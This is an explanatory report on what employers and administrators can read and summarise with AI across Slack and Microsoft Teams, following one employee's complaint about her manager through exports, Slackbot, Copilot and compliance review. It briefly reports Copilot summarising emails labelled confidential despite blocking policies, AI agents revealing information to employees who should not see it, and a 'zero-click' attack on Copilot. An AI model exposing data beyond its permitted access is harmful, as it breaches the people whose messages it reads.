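# AI summaries of employee chat for workplace administrators: what employers can see and what limits apply

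## What is an AI summary of workplace chat, and who can receive one?

An AI summary of workplace chat is a short text that a language model generates from the messages employees send one another on a system such as Slack, Microsoft Teams or Google Chat. A language model is software that produces text in response to written instructions, using patterns extracted from very large amounts of existing text. The summary may cover a single thread or several years of conversation across a company. Most people first encounter these summaries as a convenient way to catch up on a busy channel after time away. The same technique can also give an employer a summary of conversations it took no part in. Whether it does depends on who requests the summary and which messages the software can access.

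### Private from colleagues, not from the employer

Workplace chat systems sort messages by audience. On Slack, any member of the workspace (the employer's own area of the system) can find, read and join a public channel, though guests cannot. People can join a private channel only if an existing member adds them, and Slack's help pages say its messages appear in search only for people in the channel. A direct message, or DM, goes to specific people, and other members of the workspace cannot see it. Teams and Google Chat make similar distinctions under different names.

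"Private" here describes what colleagues can see. The chat company stores the messages on servers it runs on the employer's behalf. Under Slack's *Privacy Policy* (2023), the organisation that signed the contract controls the workspace and its contents, and may access, export, share and remove messages. The policy calls the employer the "controller", the data protection law term for the party that decides what happens to personal data, and Slack the "processor", the party that handles it on instruction. Microsoft similarly warns people with work accounts that the organisation providing the account can access and process their communications and files.

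Slack's encryption and default retention settings make this control practical. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Slack vs. Microsoft Teams*, Slack encrypts messages in transit and on its servers, but not end to end. End-to-end encryption would let only the sender and recipient unlock a message. Without it, an employer can obtain a readable copy. Under Slack's *Data retention policy*, the default is to keep everything for as long as the workspace exists, so a DM from four years ago is probably still there unless the employer has changed the setting or someone has deleted the message.

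The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tells its staff in *Slack Messages and Privacy* that no manager or department head can automatically read private channels or DMs. But authorised staff may get access to them to investigate a security incident or an alleged policy violation, to support litigation, or to answer a request under the state's public records law. Public records requests apply to the university because it is a public body, and a private company would not normally face them.

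### The possible recipients

An ordinary member is anyone with an account. If the employer has switched the features on, members can summarise unread messages, the last seven days or a chosen range of dates in any conversation they belong to. On some plans, Slack also offers a recap each morning of channels they have picked and answers questions they type in their own words.

A line manager has less access than many employees suppose. Slack's published table of roles includes owners, administrators, members, guests and several specialist roles, but not line managers. A department head may therefore have the same access as a new hire. Managers who learn what is in other people's DMs usually learn it from someone with more access.

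The workspace owner is the most likely such person. Owners control the settings and, on some plans and with Slack's approval, can export private conversations. In a large organisation, they can also delegate their powers. One employee may handle exports, another legal holds (orders to preserve messages for litigation) and a third the review of flagged content, while a fourth may see only usage statistics. The person with access to everyone's DMs may therefore be an IT technician rather than an executive.

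A compliance reviewer examines messages because a law, an investigation or a company policy calls for it. Reviewers may work in the legal, security or human resources department, or for an outside law firm.

An outside vendor is a separate company whose software copies or scans messages with the employer's permission. Slack's Discovery API is an interface that lets approved outside tools copy or act on all messages in an Enterprise organisation. Salesforce, which owns Slack, describes the process in *Use the Discovery API for data security integrations*. When an employee posts a message, the API packages it in JSON, a standard data format, and Slack sends it to the vendor's data warehouse. By default, an archiving app collects messages from public channels, private channels and DMs. The employer can then search the vendor's copy without opening Slack.

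### How a model condenses thousands of messages

The system first chooses which messages to summarize. If a member asks for a summary of one channel, it takes everything posted there between two dates. A question such as "why did we drop the March launch?" is harder because the relevant messages could be anywhere. Slack uses separate ranking software to find and sort the messages most likely to be relevant. The system then puts the chosen messages in a prompt, the block of text that goes to the language model, along with instructions on what to write. The model generates the summary, and the system may add links to the messages behind each point.

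Slack's AI summaries use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system selects messages and puts them in the model's prompt. The model isn't trained on the company's messages and doesn't retain them after answering. Its information about the company comes from the prompt, so whoever controls which messages are selected controls what the summary can contain.

Large archives add a complication, because a model can accept only a limited amount of text at once. Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, ran into this when they exported seven and a half years of one company's Slack messages and had seven language models estimate what each employee knew about. Their software measured text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It took a fixed share of the model's limit as a safety margin, subtracted the space needed for the instructions and the answer, and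 cut the archive into pieces of the size that remained:

number of requests = archive length ÷ (share × model's limit − instructions − room for the answer), rounded up

For a model with a limit of 128,000 tokens, the researchers typically used 75% of the limit, which leaves roughly 95,000 tokens for messages in each request. An archive of a million tokens would then take about eleven requests. The software then averaged each person's results across channels. Because the model never processed the whole archive at once, a remark that depended on another for its meaning could be misread if the two were in different pieces.

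The links at the end matter because models sometimes omit or distort what people wrote. A member who doubts a Slack summary can click through to the original message, but a manager who receives a report prepared from somebody else's export may have no right to open the originals, and so may be unable to check the report against them.

How long a summary lasts depends on how it is produced. According to Slack, a summary that a member requests disappears when the member closes it, while morning recaps stay available for 90 days. If an automated workflow posts a summary of a public channel into a conversation, that post lasts as long as the employer's retention settings allow.

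### What employers could not easily do before

Employers have long been able to search and read chat archives. Suppose an employee, Ruth, sends this DM to her colleague Owen about their manager: "Martin moved the deadline again and told the client it was our fault. I'm done covering for him." A keyword search for "unhappy", "complaint" or "bullying" would miss it. A search for "Martin" would return it along with every message about meetings with Martin. Someone reading the whole archive would notice it, but reading is slow. The company in Watanabe and Ishimaru's research had only 43 users and 27,188 messages. At ten seconds a message, one person would need about 75 hours, or two working weeks, to read them all.

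The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, argues that this labour was the real limit on mass spying. Wiretaps and hidden microphones are old, but somebody had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them, and keyword filters are crude and easy to dodge. Language models can do this interpretive work. Once the conversations are stored, Schneier writes, a model can search back through them in bulk to find who has discussed a given topic in the past month, how the discussion has changed, who passes on whose instructions, and who confides in whom.

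Schneier's essay is mainly about governments and advertisers, and it is a forecast rather than a report of measurements. He concedes that the tools miss important things and make mistakes, but adds that people do too. His argument still fits employers fairly well, because they don't need to record conversations when they already have a written archive with a name and time on every message.

The largest change is that an employer can ask broad questions, such as "What are staff unhappy about?" The employer doesn't have to guess which words to look for, as in a keyword search, or start with a suspect or an incident, as investigations usually do. A model that receives Ruth's message along with several thousand others can group it with other remarks about shifting deadlines, even though nobody used the word "unhappy" or had any reason to look at Ruth.

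### Permission-limited summaries and compliance access

It follows that the important fact about any summary is where its messages came from.

A permission-limited summary draws only on messages that the person asking can already open. Slack's *How we built enterprise search to be secure and private* explains that the software checks the asker's access control list, a record of what that person may see, before any text goes to the model. Microsoft describes the same limit for its Copilot assistant, which draws only on material the user has at least permission to view. These are the vendors' accounts of their own products, but any employee can test the limit by asking the assistant about a conversation they know of but do not belong to.

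The limit depends on membership, not rank. According to Slack, a chief executive who asks for a summary gets nothing from private channels they haven't joined. The limit doesn't cover public channels, which are open to every member, so a single question can now bring up a three-year-old complaint that hardly anyone would have scrolled back to find.

Compliance access means access to other people's private messages through an export, a special interface or a legal search tool. It draws on the archive, so the person using it does not need to belong to the conversation. Under the rules in Slack's *Export your workspace data*, for example, an owner must apply to export private channels and DMs, and once approved can download the messages as JSON files. Slack's access control lists do not apply to the downloaded files, so anyone who has them can give them to a language model.

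Compliance access predates AI. An employer with an approved export could have read Ruth's DM ten years ago. But nobody was likely to unless a lawsuit or an investigation involved Ruth or Martin, because reading everyone's messages just in case took too much work. A language model removes most of that work, so employees lose a protection that no rule had given them.

### One message, four routes

Ruth's DM can meet an AI system in several ways, and what Martin learns is different in each.

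Martin might ask his own assistant what has been frustrating his team this month. The software checks Martin's access list, does not find the conversation between Ruth and Owen, and sends none of it to the model. Martin's answer draws on public channels, private channels he belongs to and his own DMs. Owen is a party to the conversation, so his assistant can use Ruth's message. Slack lets members share an assistant's answer in a channel or a DM, so Owen could carelessly post an answer based on Ruth's complaint where Martin will read it. The permission limit controls what goes into a summary but not where people send it afterwards.

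An export fed to a model works differently. Say three people have resigned and the human resources director wants to know why. An owner with an approved export downloads the files, and an analyst gives them to a model with the director's question. (Whether the vendor's terms or the law permit this use is a separate matter.) The owner and the analyst now have Ruth's exact words. The director sees a report, which may include Ruth's name and a quotation if the analyst asked for them, and decides what to show Martin.

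Outside AI providers may also receive employee chat. Watanabe and Ishimaru used cloud services, so pieces of the company's chat went to such providers, and they warn that many organisations would find this unacceptable. Running a model on the employer's own machines would avoid the problem. Their research also shows how easily an employer could turn a chat export into a file on each employee. They prompted the model to list one person's skills, rate the evidence for each and give a brief reason. An employer could have it list grievances instead by rewriting a few lines of the prompt. The researchers used coded identifiers and had the consent of the 27 people whose results they evaluated.

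Compliance alert software checks messages against policies the employer set in advance. Slack gives the example of tools that look for credit card and social security numbers. A policy like that would not flag Ruth's DM. A broader policy on misconduct might, perhaps for the wrong reason, since "covering for him" could suggest that Ruth has been hiding something. A reviewer would then see the message, though some tools replace her name with a label that an authorised person can reverse. Martin would see nothing unless the reviewer took the matter further, in which case Ruth's private complaint might reach him as part of an investigation into her.

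The last route is an aggregate mood report, which covers a group and shows no individual's messages or scores. It relies on sentiment analysis, software that labels text as positive, negative or neutral, or assigns it an emotion. The software counts Ruth's message as negative and combines it with the rest of the team's messages, and a line on a chart dips. The human resources department and Martin may both see the chart. *Employee listening* (Green, 2026) quotes Anna Tavis, a New York University specialist, who expects managers to arrive at staff check-ins with something like a dashboard of the whole team.

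Nobody looking at that chart can read what Ruth wrote or learn much from it. Keyia Burton of the research firm Gartner told Green that such analysis can flag a drop in a team's tone but not whether workload, a manager or a reorganisation caused it. Ruth had stated the cause in her message, but the averaging removed it. The chart also doesn't necessarily mean that the software's access is limited. If Ruth's DM moved the line, the software had access to private messages, even though the report displays none. And if Martin manages only three people, a sudden dip in the week he blamed them in front of a client may be enough for him to guess who was complaining.

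## What can administrators read and summarise on Slack?

How an employer could access a message like Ruth's depends largely on its Slack plan. The four plans are Free, Pro, Business+ and Enterprise. On the first three, Workspace Owners run the workspace, and one of them, the Primary Owner, has the final say. Enterprise lets a large company join several workspaces into one organisation under Org Owners.

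### Exports on each plan

On every plan, Slack lets owners and administrators download the messages in public channels without having to apply for access. Any member can already read these messages, but the download puts them in a file that an administrator can give to a language model. The rules for private channels and DMs depend on the plan.

| Plan | Public channels | Private channels and DMs | Who applies | Who approves | Other options and limits |
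|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Yes | Only case by case, on legal grounds or with members' consent | Workspace Owner | Primary Owner and Slack | Public exports leave out data more than a year old |
| Pro | Yes | Only case by case, on the same grounds | Workspace Owner | Primary Owner and Slack | Older messages may be missing if the workspace began on Free |
| Business+ | Yes | Yes, through a self-serve tool after approval | Workspace Owner | Primary Owner and Slack | Weekly or monthly exports |
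| Enterprise | Yes | Yes, through a self-serve tool after approval | Org Owner | Slack | Exports of one member's conversations; Discovery API |

Slack's comparison of its plans lists DM exports as unavailable on Free and Pro. But its guide to import and export tools says that Workspace Owners on these plans may apply to export DMs "under limited circumstances". Each time, Slack rejects the application unless the owner shows valid legal process, the consent of members, or a requirement or right under applicable law to export the data. Slack doesn't specify whether every member must consent or only those whose messages the owner wants. The third ground could be wide or narrow depending on the country, because it covers an employer's rights as well as its duties. If Ruth worked for a ten-person firm on Pro, and Martin owned both the firm and the workspace, he would still have to show Slack one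 of these grounds to export her DM.

On Business+, an owner has to apply only once for the self-serve export tool. Slack's support team emails the Primary Owner for approval, and Slack then reviews the application. After that, the owner can export every conversation in the workspace or schedule a weekly or monthly export, each covering only the latest period. Slack requires the owner to make sure that suitable employment agreements and company policies are in place and that every export is lawful, but it leaves that judgement to the owner. In a small company, the owner who applies may also be the Primary Owner who approves. Ruth and Owen have no part in the process. Slack warns employers that the law or their own policies may require them to tell staff about exports, but its guides don't mention Slack notifying the people whose messages are exported.

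Enterprise exports can be more selective. Once Slack's support team has given an Org Owner access, the owner can choose messages by conversation type, workspace or member. If the employer selected only Ruth, the export would contain everything she wrote, Owen's replies and messages from anyone else who had written to her. Most Slack exports contain links to files, but a single-member export in plain text contains the files themselves. If the company lets members flag messages for review, a full export also includes the flagged content and the reviewers' comments. The company can also let someone who isn't an owner run exports by assigning them the Export Admin role.

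Business+ and Enterprise exports of private conversations also include what members type to Slackbot, the AI assistant built into Slack. Gizmodo's *Your Slack Is Infected With an AI Agent Now* criticised Slack for not disclosing whether anyone else can see what a user and Slackbot see. Under the export rules, an employer with an approved export can read the conversation, which answers at least part of that question.

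### The Discovery API

Unlike an export, which is a snapshot, the Discovery API can keep an outside archive up to date. Any Org Owner can ask Slack to turn it on, and every Org Owner can then use it. It gives access to all messages and files that the organisation's workspaces have kept, back to the day each workspace was created.

Two kinds of outside tool use the connection. eDiscovery tools search, preserve and collect records for legal cases or investigations, and can typically read messages but not change them. Data loss prevention tools look for confidential information leaving the company, and can also quarantine or remove a message. Slack says archiving doesn't affect how members use the workspace, so an employee is unlikely to notice it.

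Messages can also end up in another company's archive, because Slack Connect lets two organisations share a channel or exchange DMs, and eDiscovery exports include those conversations. If Ruth had complained to a contact at the client instead of to Owen, her message could be in the client's archive as well as her employer's.

Slack's platform guidelines allow the Discovery API to be used only for security and compliance, and give eDiscovery, archiving and data loss prevention as examples. A weekly report on what staff resent about their managers doesn't look much like any of these. But Slack also lists human resources issues among the reasons a customer might need an export, and it doesn't define "compliance". Its approved partners include Aware, whose software analyses employee messages for large employers. The rule seems to exclude analysing messages out of general curiosity about staff,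 but an employer would have a better argument that the same analysis was allowed if it described it as a search for misconduct.

### What Slackbot will show an owner

When owners use Slackbot, Slack applies the same permission limit to them as to everyone else, regardless of their powers over exports. If an owner asked "What has Ruth said about Martin?", the answer would draw only on public channels and the owner's own private channels and DMs.

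Summaries follow the same rule. Slack checks access at the time of the request and says its AI search never returns a result that ordinary search would not. So if an owner or employee types "Martin" into the search box and the DM doesn't come up, asking Slackbot shouldn't bring it up either. Owners can switch AI features off, and on Enterprise they can limit them to certain people, but Slack describes no setting that lets an owner's Slackbot read other people's private conversations.

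Public material can still be revealing. Slackbot has a "deep research" option that spends up to ten minutes searching channels, files, the web and connected systems before writing a long report. An owner could use it to collect every complaint staff had made in public channels about shifting deadlines. Martin or a new hire could do the same if the employer had left the feature on. Salesforce has also extended Slackbot to free users, according to UC Today's *Benioff Says Slack Was Always Built for the Agentic Era*, so this kind of search no longer requires a paid plan.

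### Marc Benioff's question

In May 2026, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff described using Slackbot in this way on the *All-In* podcast. Fast Company's *Your boss’s AI may already be reading your Slack messages* gives the fullest account of his remarks. Because companies run on Slack, he said, "all your DMs, all your channels, we're reading that now through the AI". He said he used it himself and could ask it anything about his company, such as "What are my employees upset about?"

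If Benioff meant that he could get answers from other people's DMs, his remark contradicts Slack's permission rule. A Salesforce representative told Business Insider that he meant public, companywide channels, not private messages. That explanation matches Slack's documentation but is slightly too narrow, because Slackbot could also draw on Benioff's own DMs and on private channels he belongs to. He may have been describing the product loosely, since Slackbot does read DMs, but only for the people in them. Salesforce is the only source for which channels he used.

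Press coverage paired Benioff's remarks with criticism from Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University. Kak had warned that monitoring workplace messages has a "chilling effect", meaning that people hold back lawful speech because they think someone may be watching, and had called it a matter of workers' rights as much as privacy. According to Fast Company, she said this to CNBC earlier, about such monitoring in general. She was not replying to Benioff, so her comment is not evidence that he read anyone's DMs.

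The clarification doesn't fully address her concern, because people may also hold back in a public channel if they expect the chief executive to receive a summary of their complaints. Entrepreneur's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Uses AI to Monitor Employee Conversations* advised readers who vent to co-workers to do it offline, or at least off the company's Slack, which is what Kak predicted people would do.

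### Giving an export to another model

Benioff's question becomes more intrusive if an employer enters it into another model along with an approved export, as in the case of the human resources director and the three resignations. It is hard to tell whether Slack's terms allow this, because the relevant rules are spread across several documents and most of them concern apps.

Slack's current API terms, in effect since October 2025, contain the most specific restrictions (Slack, 2025). A developer that offers an app to other organisations may not use Slack data to train a large language model. It also may not export messages in bulk without a separate agreement, such as one for approved uses of the Discovery API. In a note on changes to the terms, Slack says this part has "always only applied" to third-party apps, not to tools a customer builds for itself.

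These terms therefore do little to stop an employer analysing its own export. Even if the ban on training applied to Ruth's employer, it wouldn't help her, because summarising her message requires no training. The terms also cover only data obtained through Slack's APIs, the interfaces that other software uses to connect to Slack, so a file that an owner downloads from the export page may not be covered.

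The App Developer Policy is stricter. Slack (2024) forbids developers from accessing data "for surveillance purposes" or helping anyone else do so. It also forbids them from collecting data without proper consent or building profiles of users beyond what the app needs to work. The policy covers any software that uses Slack's APIs, with no general exemption for a company's internal tools, so an in-house program that followed Ruth's messages through an API could well break it. But Slack doesn't define surveillance, and an analyst who uploads a downloaded file to a model isn't using an API.

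Slack offers the export of all conversations "for legal and regulatory compliance", and owners may use it only as needed and as the law permits. Slack's examples are a harassment or trade-secrets investigation, a financial regulator's archiving rule, a court order, and a former employee's request for their own data. An employer that obtained the tool for one of these reasons and then used it to survey staff grievances would have trouble justifying that use. The use might also be hard to detect, because Slack's guides describe no check on what happens to the file after the download.

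Slack's supplemental terms also put the responsibility on the employer. Under the version published in February (Slack, 2026), the customer owns its data and whatever Slack's AI features generate from it, and must review that output for accuracy and legality before using it. These documents don't clearly forbid or permit an employer to run its own export through another model, and a company may have negotiated different terms. In most cases, employment and privacy law and any promises in her employer's policies will protect Ruth better than these terms.

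### The 2025 restrictions and the dispute with Glean

The restrictions on outside apps are fairly new. Slack's earlier API terms (2022) contained no clause on training language models, bulk exports or the Discovery API. On 29 May 2025 the company announced a revision, effective immediately for new apps and a month later for existing ones. Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) lists three changes: developers must sell apps through Slack's Marketplace, outside apps face tighter limits on how they store, use and share data, and certain APIs get clearer rules. The revised terms also ban training language models, though the developer policy had included such a ban since December 2024.

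Slack also cut the speed at which some apps can read messages. Under Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025), a commercial app that Slack has not approved for the Marketplace may make one request a minute and receive at most 15 messages each time. The limit applies to new apps and to new installations of older ones. A customer's internal app keeps its old allowance of 1,000 messages per request and at least 50 requests a minute:

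unapproved commercial app: 15 × 1 = 15 messages a minute

internal app: 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 messages a minute

At those rates, the unapproved app would take about 231 days to copy an archive of five million messages, and the internal app would take 100 minutes. Real copying would be slower, because an app has to request each channel and thread separately. The employer's internal app still can't read Ruth's DM, because the permission for reading DMs covers only conversations to which someone has added the app. An employer that wants everyone's DMs therefore needs an export or the Discovery API.

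Slack's stated reason was security. An unvetted app that copies conversations in bulk could leak them, and people outside a private channel may be able to read its messages in a copy held elsewhere. Both risks are real for employees. If an outside search company were breached, far more people than Martin could read Ruth's complaint.

Glean, whose software lets staff search across all their employer's applications, had been copying customers' Slack messages into a permanent index. It told customers that the new terms would hamper their ability to use their own data with their chosen AI platform, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail that drew on reporting by The Information. A Salesforce spokesperson replied that AI raised critical questions about customer data and that Salesforce wanted to handle them in a "thoughtful and transparent" way.

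National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) reports that many in the industry suspected Salesforce wanted to keep valuable conversations for its own AI products. The article also warned that companies with internal language models built on Slack archives would have to redesign them. This seems to conflict with Slack's later statement that the rules on distributed apps had never covered internal ones. The lawyers may have read the May terms too broadly, or Slack may have written them too loosely. In either case, an employer relying on the article would have thought itself more restricted than Slack now says it is.

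Slack's conduct lends the commercial explanation some support. Tech Trenches' *Salesforce Locked Slack for Privacy, Then Opened It for a Partner*, a critical commentary, points out that Slack's AI was already reading the same message history when the company stopped rivals from keeping permanent copies of it. The supplemental terms let Salesforce use customer data to train models for services the customer has access to, unless the customer opts out, although Slack says it never uses the data to train large language models. Outside AI companies can still get access on Slack's conditions, and Salesforce has named Anthropic, Google and Perplexity among the firms building apps that use Slack conversations. Bratton, in *Salesforce Employees Worry Over Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack*, describes Salesforce promoting an Anthropic product that stays in group chats and remembers everything people discuss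 there.

The replacement that Slack offers these companies gives employees some protection. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* describes how an approved app can search messages when a user asks a question. The app gets only what that user can see, must not store or copy the results, and needs consent from both the user and an administrator before it can search private channels or DMs. If Ruth refused, the app could not search her DMs for her, but Owen could still let it search their conversation for him.

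The 2025 changes do little to protect employees from their employer, because the new rate limit doesn't apply to internal apps, approved exports or the Discovery API, which are the tools an employer would use to study its own staff. The changes do protect employees from careless or greedy vendors, and Salesforce from some of its competitors.

### What members can check

According to Slack, anyone with an account can browse the list of owners and administrators in their workspace, so employees can find out whom to ask. Useful questions include which plan the company has, whether Slack has approved an export of all conversations, and whether that export runs on a schedule. On Enterprise, employees can also ask whether the Discovery API is on and which vendor receives the messages. The employer may decline to answer, but Slack makes owners on Business+ and Enterprise plans responsible for having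 suitable policies in place before they export private conversations, and an employee can reasonably ask to see those policies.

Retention is also worth asking about, because an export can contain only what the workspace has kept. A company that deletes DMs after 90 days has much less for a model to summarise than one that has kept everything since 2019. In a channel shared with another company, such as the one Ruth's employer shares with its client, each company's retention settings apply to its own members' messages.

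Members can view their past conversations with Slackbot themselves in its History tab, and an approved export could include those conversations. They can also withdraw any consent they have given for an outside AI app to search their private channels and DMs, but this doesn't affect exports or the Discovery API, which don't require their consent.

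## What can administrators read and summarise on Microsoft Teams and Google Chat?

Microsoft sells its own tools for scanning and searching Teams as part of Purview, a set of compliance products. Google sells a search and export tool called Vault. On Slack, by contrast, an employer that wants to scan everyone's DMs usually has to export them or use an outside tool. Microsoft and Google also offer ordinary users an AI assistant with a permission limit like Slackbot's.

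Three Microsoft products could access Ruth's DM if she had sent it on Teams. They are easy to confuse, partly because they all have AI features called "Copilot". Microsoft often changes its bundles, so the licences below are only a guide.

| Product | Messages it draws on | Usual licence | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Those the user can already open | A paid Copilot licence for each user | Any licensed user, with no administrative role |
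| eDiscovery | Those of people involved in a case | Basic tools with the E3 plan, premium tools with E5 or an add-on | Members of the eDiscovery Manager role group |
| Communication Compliance | Those that match a policy | E5 or a compliance add-on | Analysts and investigators named as reviewers in the policy |

### Copilot's permission rule

If Martin asked Microsoft 365 Copilot what Ruth thinks of him, it would leave her DM to Owen out of the answer because Martin doesn't have permission to read it. But this protection depends on permissions being set correctly. John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that many employees can open far more than anyone intended, because a site is shared with the whole company or nobody has reviewed a group's membership in years. Microsoft calls this oversharing and lists it among the most common risks of introducing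 Copilot. If Owen pasted Ruth's message into a notes file on a site that all staff can open, Copilot could use it to answer Martin's question while still respecting his permissions, even though he would probably never have found the file by browsing.

The TikTok in John's title is a comedy sketch in which Copilot tells an employee called Brenda that her job ends in February. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that he had seen many real cases of AI agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it. Like Schneier, he noted that searching no longer takes the effort it once did, because "agents don't get frustrated or tired". His remarks are evidence that such leaks happen, but he gave no figures on how often, and Zenity sells protection against them.

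### The confidential email fault

In addition to permissions, employers can label material as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from using it, even for someone who is allowed to open it. Microsoft is still refining this control. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) describes a change that lets employers link to their own compliance guidance in the message users see when the policy blocks Copilot.

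In early 2026, Copilot Chat, Microsoft's AI chat tool for Word, Outlook and other office programs, summarised emails labelled confidential despite policies that should have prevented it. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, Microsoft identified the fault on 21 January. It affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders but not inboxes. Microsoft blamed a code error, so employers' settings were not the cause.

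In a statement carried by the BBC and GMX, Microsoft said that its access controls had "remained intact" and that it had corrected the fault for business customers worldwide. It also said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. That is plausible, because the affected emails were ones that users had written themselves, so one employee could not have used the fault to read another's mail. But an employer that had labelled a redundancy plan confidential to keep it away from AI did not get that protection. TechRadar presumed that Copilot could also read incoming messages quoted in the sent emails, which would have exposed what other people had written too.

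The reports concern email, not Teams chats, but they are relevant to chat summaries because employees cannot check whether a control of this kind is working. John also mentions a different failure from June 2025, when researchers disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they called the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim did not have to click on anything.

### eDiscovery searches

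eDiscovery gives an employer compliance access to Teams, which stores compliance records of its conversations for authorised investigators to search. An investigator looking into Martin's dealings with the client could search Owen's messages for "Martin" and find Ruth's DM.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Purview eDiscovery Simplifies Content Searches in February 2026* describes Microsoft's plan to remove features from its simpler content search, so that anyone who wanted the full set of tools would have to open a formal eDiscovery case.

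Within a case, investigators put the material they have collected into a review set. According to the training unit *Copilot in Microsoft Purview*, Copilot can write contextual summaries of this evidence and answer follow-up questions. Copilot could therefore summarise Ruth's message even if no other Microsoft tool had flagged it, provided an investigator had first collected it.

Microsoft has also planned a tool for finding patterns across an entire review set. CloudScout's *2026 CW 04 Microsoft 365 Roadmap changes* (2026) describes database queries that find trends and display them as charts. CloudScout's *2026 CW 09 Microsoft 365 Roadmap changes* (2026) shows the planned date moving from July to August 2026, though a roadmap date doesn't prove release. Reviewers would write the queries themselves, and the entry doesn't describe an assistant that could identify what staff are unhappy about.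 Still, the tool would make eDiscovery more like studying a group of people than reading messages one by one.

### Communication Compliance, from policy to action

An eDiscovery investigator normally starts with a person or dispute in mind, whereas Communication Compliance scans messages continuously and can flag people nobody suspected.

An administrator first writes a policy that specifies whose messages to check, where to look and what to look for. According to Microsoft's *Investigate and remediate Communication Compliance alerts*, a policy can cover an entire department or a single user. Its conditions can include keywords, types of sensitive information such as card numbers, and trainable classifiers, which are models that recognise categories of message such as threats, profanity, targeted harassment or stock manipulation.

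The software then scans messages from the people covered. It can also scan Teams meeting transcripts if the employer has turned on transcription. A policy with no conditions captures all meeting transcripts, but the classifiers for harassment and other business conduct don't work on transcripts.

When a message meets the conditions, the software records a match and stores a copy. If the employer had included the phrase "covering for" in a policy on hidden misconduct, Ruth's DM would match. The software keeps the copy for one year by default, but an administrator can change this to one month, six months or seven years, for every policy or for a particular one. Deleting the copy does not delete the original, and the copy can outlast the original if the employer deletes old chats sooner.

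An alert usually requires several matches. When a policy reaches the number the employer has set, the software creates the alert and emails the chosen recipient. Reviewers can also go directly to the list of matches. To open a match, they must belong to the analyst or investigator role group and be named as a reviewer in that policy.

The reviewer sees Ruth's words with a sentiment label. Microsoft advises investigators to prioritise negative messages and treat positive ones as less urgent. Ruth's message would probably be labelled negative and move up the queue. Because the label measures tone rather than wrongdoing, a cheerful message arranging a bribe could rank below hers.

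A conversation view shows as many as five messages on each side of the match, and the reviewer can expand this to 20. One flagged sentence can therefore expose up to 41 messages, including Owen's replies and anything else the two discussed nearby. The reviewer can download everything on the screen as an image, with a separate file of details such as user IDs. If the reviewer closes the matter, the tool does not keep the surrounding messages with the flagged one, but any file already downloaded would remain unchanged.

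A user activity view adds a timeline of the sender's policy matches over the past 30 days and what reviewers did about them. If the employer also uses Microsoft's Insider Risk Management, which looks for signs of risks such as data theft, the reviewer may see a risk rating for Ruth. The view can also include her Copilot prompts. To help reviewers recognise bullying, the software also looks for repeated behaviour over 30 days when someone has sent at least two messages to the same recipient.

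The reviewer can then close the match, tag it as compliant, noncompliant or questionable, ask another reviewer to look at it, send the employee a warning or remove the message from Teams. Ruth would find out if the reviewer warned her or removed her message. Microsoft does not describe any notice to the sender when a reviewer only tags a message or passes it to another reviewer.

Two of the other options could matter more to Ruth. Communication Compliance comes with a template that automatically notifies a user's manager of an alert, if a reviewer chooses to use it. Ruth's manager is Martin, and her message was a complaint about him. A reviewer who didn't notice this could start the notification and let Martin know that Ruth had been flagged.

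The reviewer can also escalate up to 100 messages into a new premium eDiscovery case without any extra permission. The software automatically enters the person concerned as the custodian, the legal term for someone whose records a case covers. A remark of 18 words could therefore lead to a much wider search of Ruth's messages.

### What the compliance summary covers

Communication Compliance has its own AI summary feature, separate from the assistant that employees use. According to Microsoft's guidance as of May 2026, Copilot summarises one flagged message at a time and does not include the surrounding Teams conversation. The message must contain at least 100 and fewer than 15,000 words.

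Ruth's 18-word DM is less than a fifth of the minimum length for a Copilot summary. Most chat messages are similarly short, so a reviewer would have to read them. Microsoft counts the words in a message and its attachments together, so Copilot could have summarised Ruth's DM if she had attached a two-page account of Martin's conduct.

The summary also depends on why the software flagged the message. Copilot writes it in the context of a Microsoft classifier, so a reviewer looking at possible stock manipulation gets a summary focused on that. The procedure in Microsoft's *Describe Communication Compliance* starts from a policy that uses such classifiers, so a match on the phrase "covering for" alone would not fit it. Reviewers may also type their own questions, but Copilot answers only those about the content of the message, so it would not answer Benioff's question, "What are my employees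 upset about?"

The feature needs additional licensing. When Microsoft announced it, the company required a licence for its Copilot for Security product (Microsoft, 2024). In its current guidance, Microsoft states only that "specific licenses" are necessary. A reviewer also needs a Communication Compliance role and access to Security Copilot, which all users in an organisation have by default.

As with a Slack export, an employer could avoid these limits by giving the messages to another model. Reviewers can export policy matches in files of up to 3 GB. But the files would contain only messages that matched a policy, so they would be a poor sample of what staff in general were saying.

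### The safeguards and who can lift them

Microsoft describes Communication Compliance as having "privacy by design". By default, it replaces usernames with reversible pseudonyms. An administrator must opt investigators in, and the software keeps an audit log of what they do.

The names are hidden from only some reviewers. Apps4.Pro's *Microsoft Purview Communication Compliance*, a guide from a software vendor, explains that analysts work with pseudonymised alerts, while investigators can view message content and escalate it. An administrator can therefore reveal the names to an analyst by moving that person to the investigator group. Pseudonyms also don't hide names in the message text. Ruth's message mentions Martin, and if Owen replied "Poor you, Ruth", the reviewer would know that she wrote the original message. In a small team, the complaint about the client might be enough to identify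 her.

Opting in applies to the investigators, not to the employees they investigate. It stops an IT technician from opening the queue without authorisation, but the employer decides whom to authorise and could choose someone in Ruth's department. Apps4.Pro says Microsoft separates the roles so that no one person can see the whole process, but Microsoft also has a combined role group, Communication Compliance, whose members can both change policies and resolve matches. In a small compliance team, one person could write the policy that flags Ruth and then judge her message.

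The audit log can show who opened or exported something, but it does not prevent them, and it helps only if someone independent of the reviewer reads it. Apps4.Pro notes that logging is usually on by default but tells administrators to check. Ruth has no access to the log, so she would have to rely on her employer, a court or a regulator to examine it.

### Gemini in Google Chat

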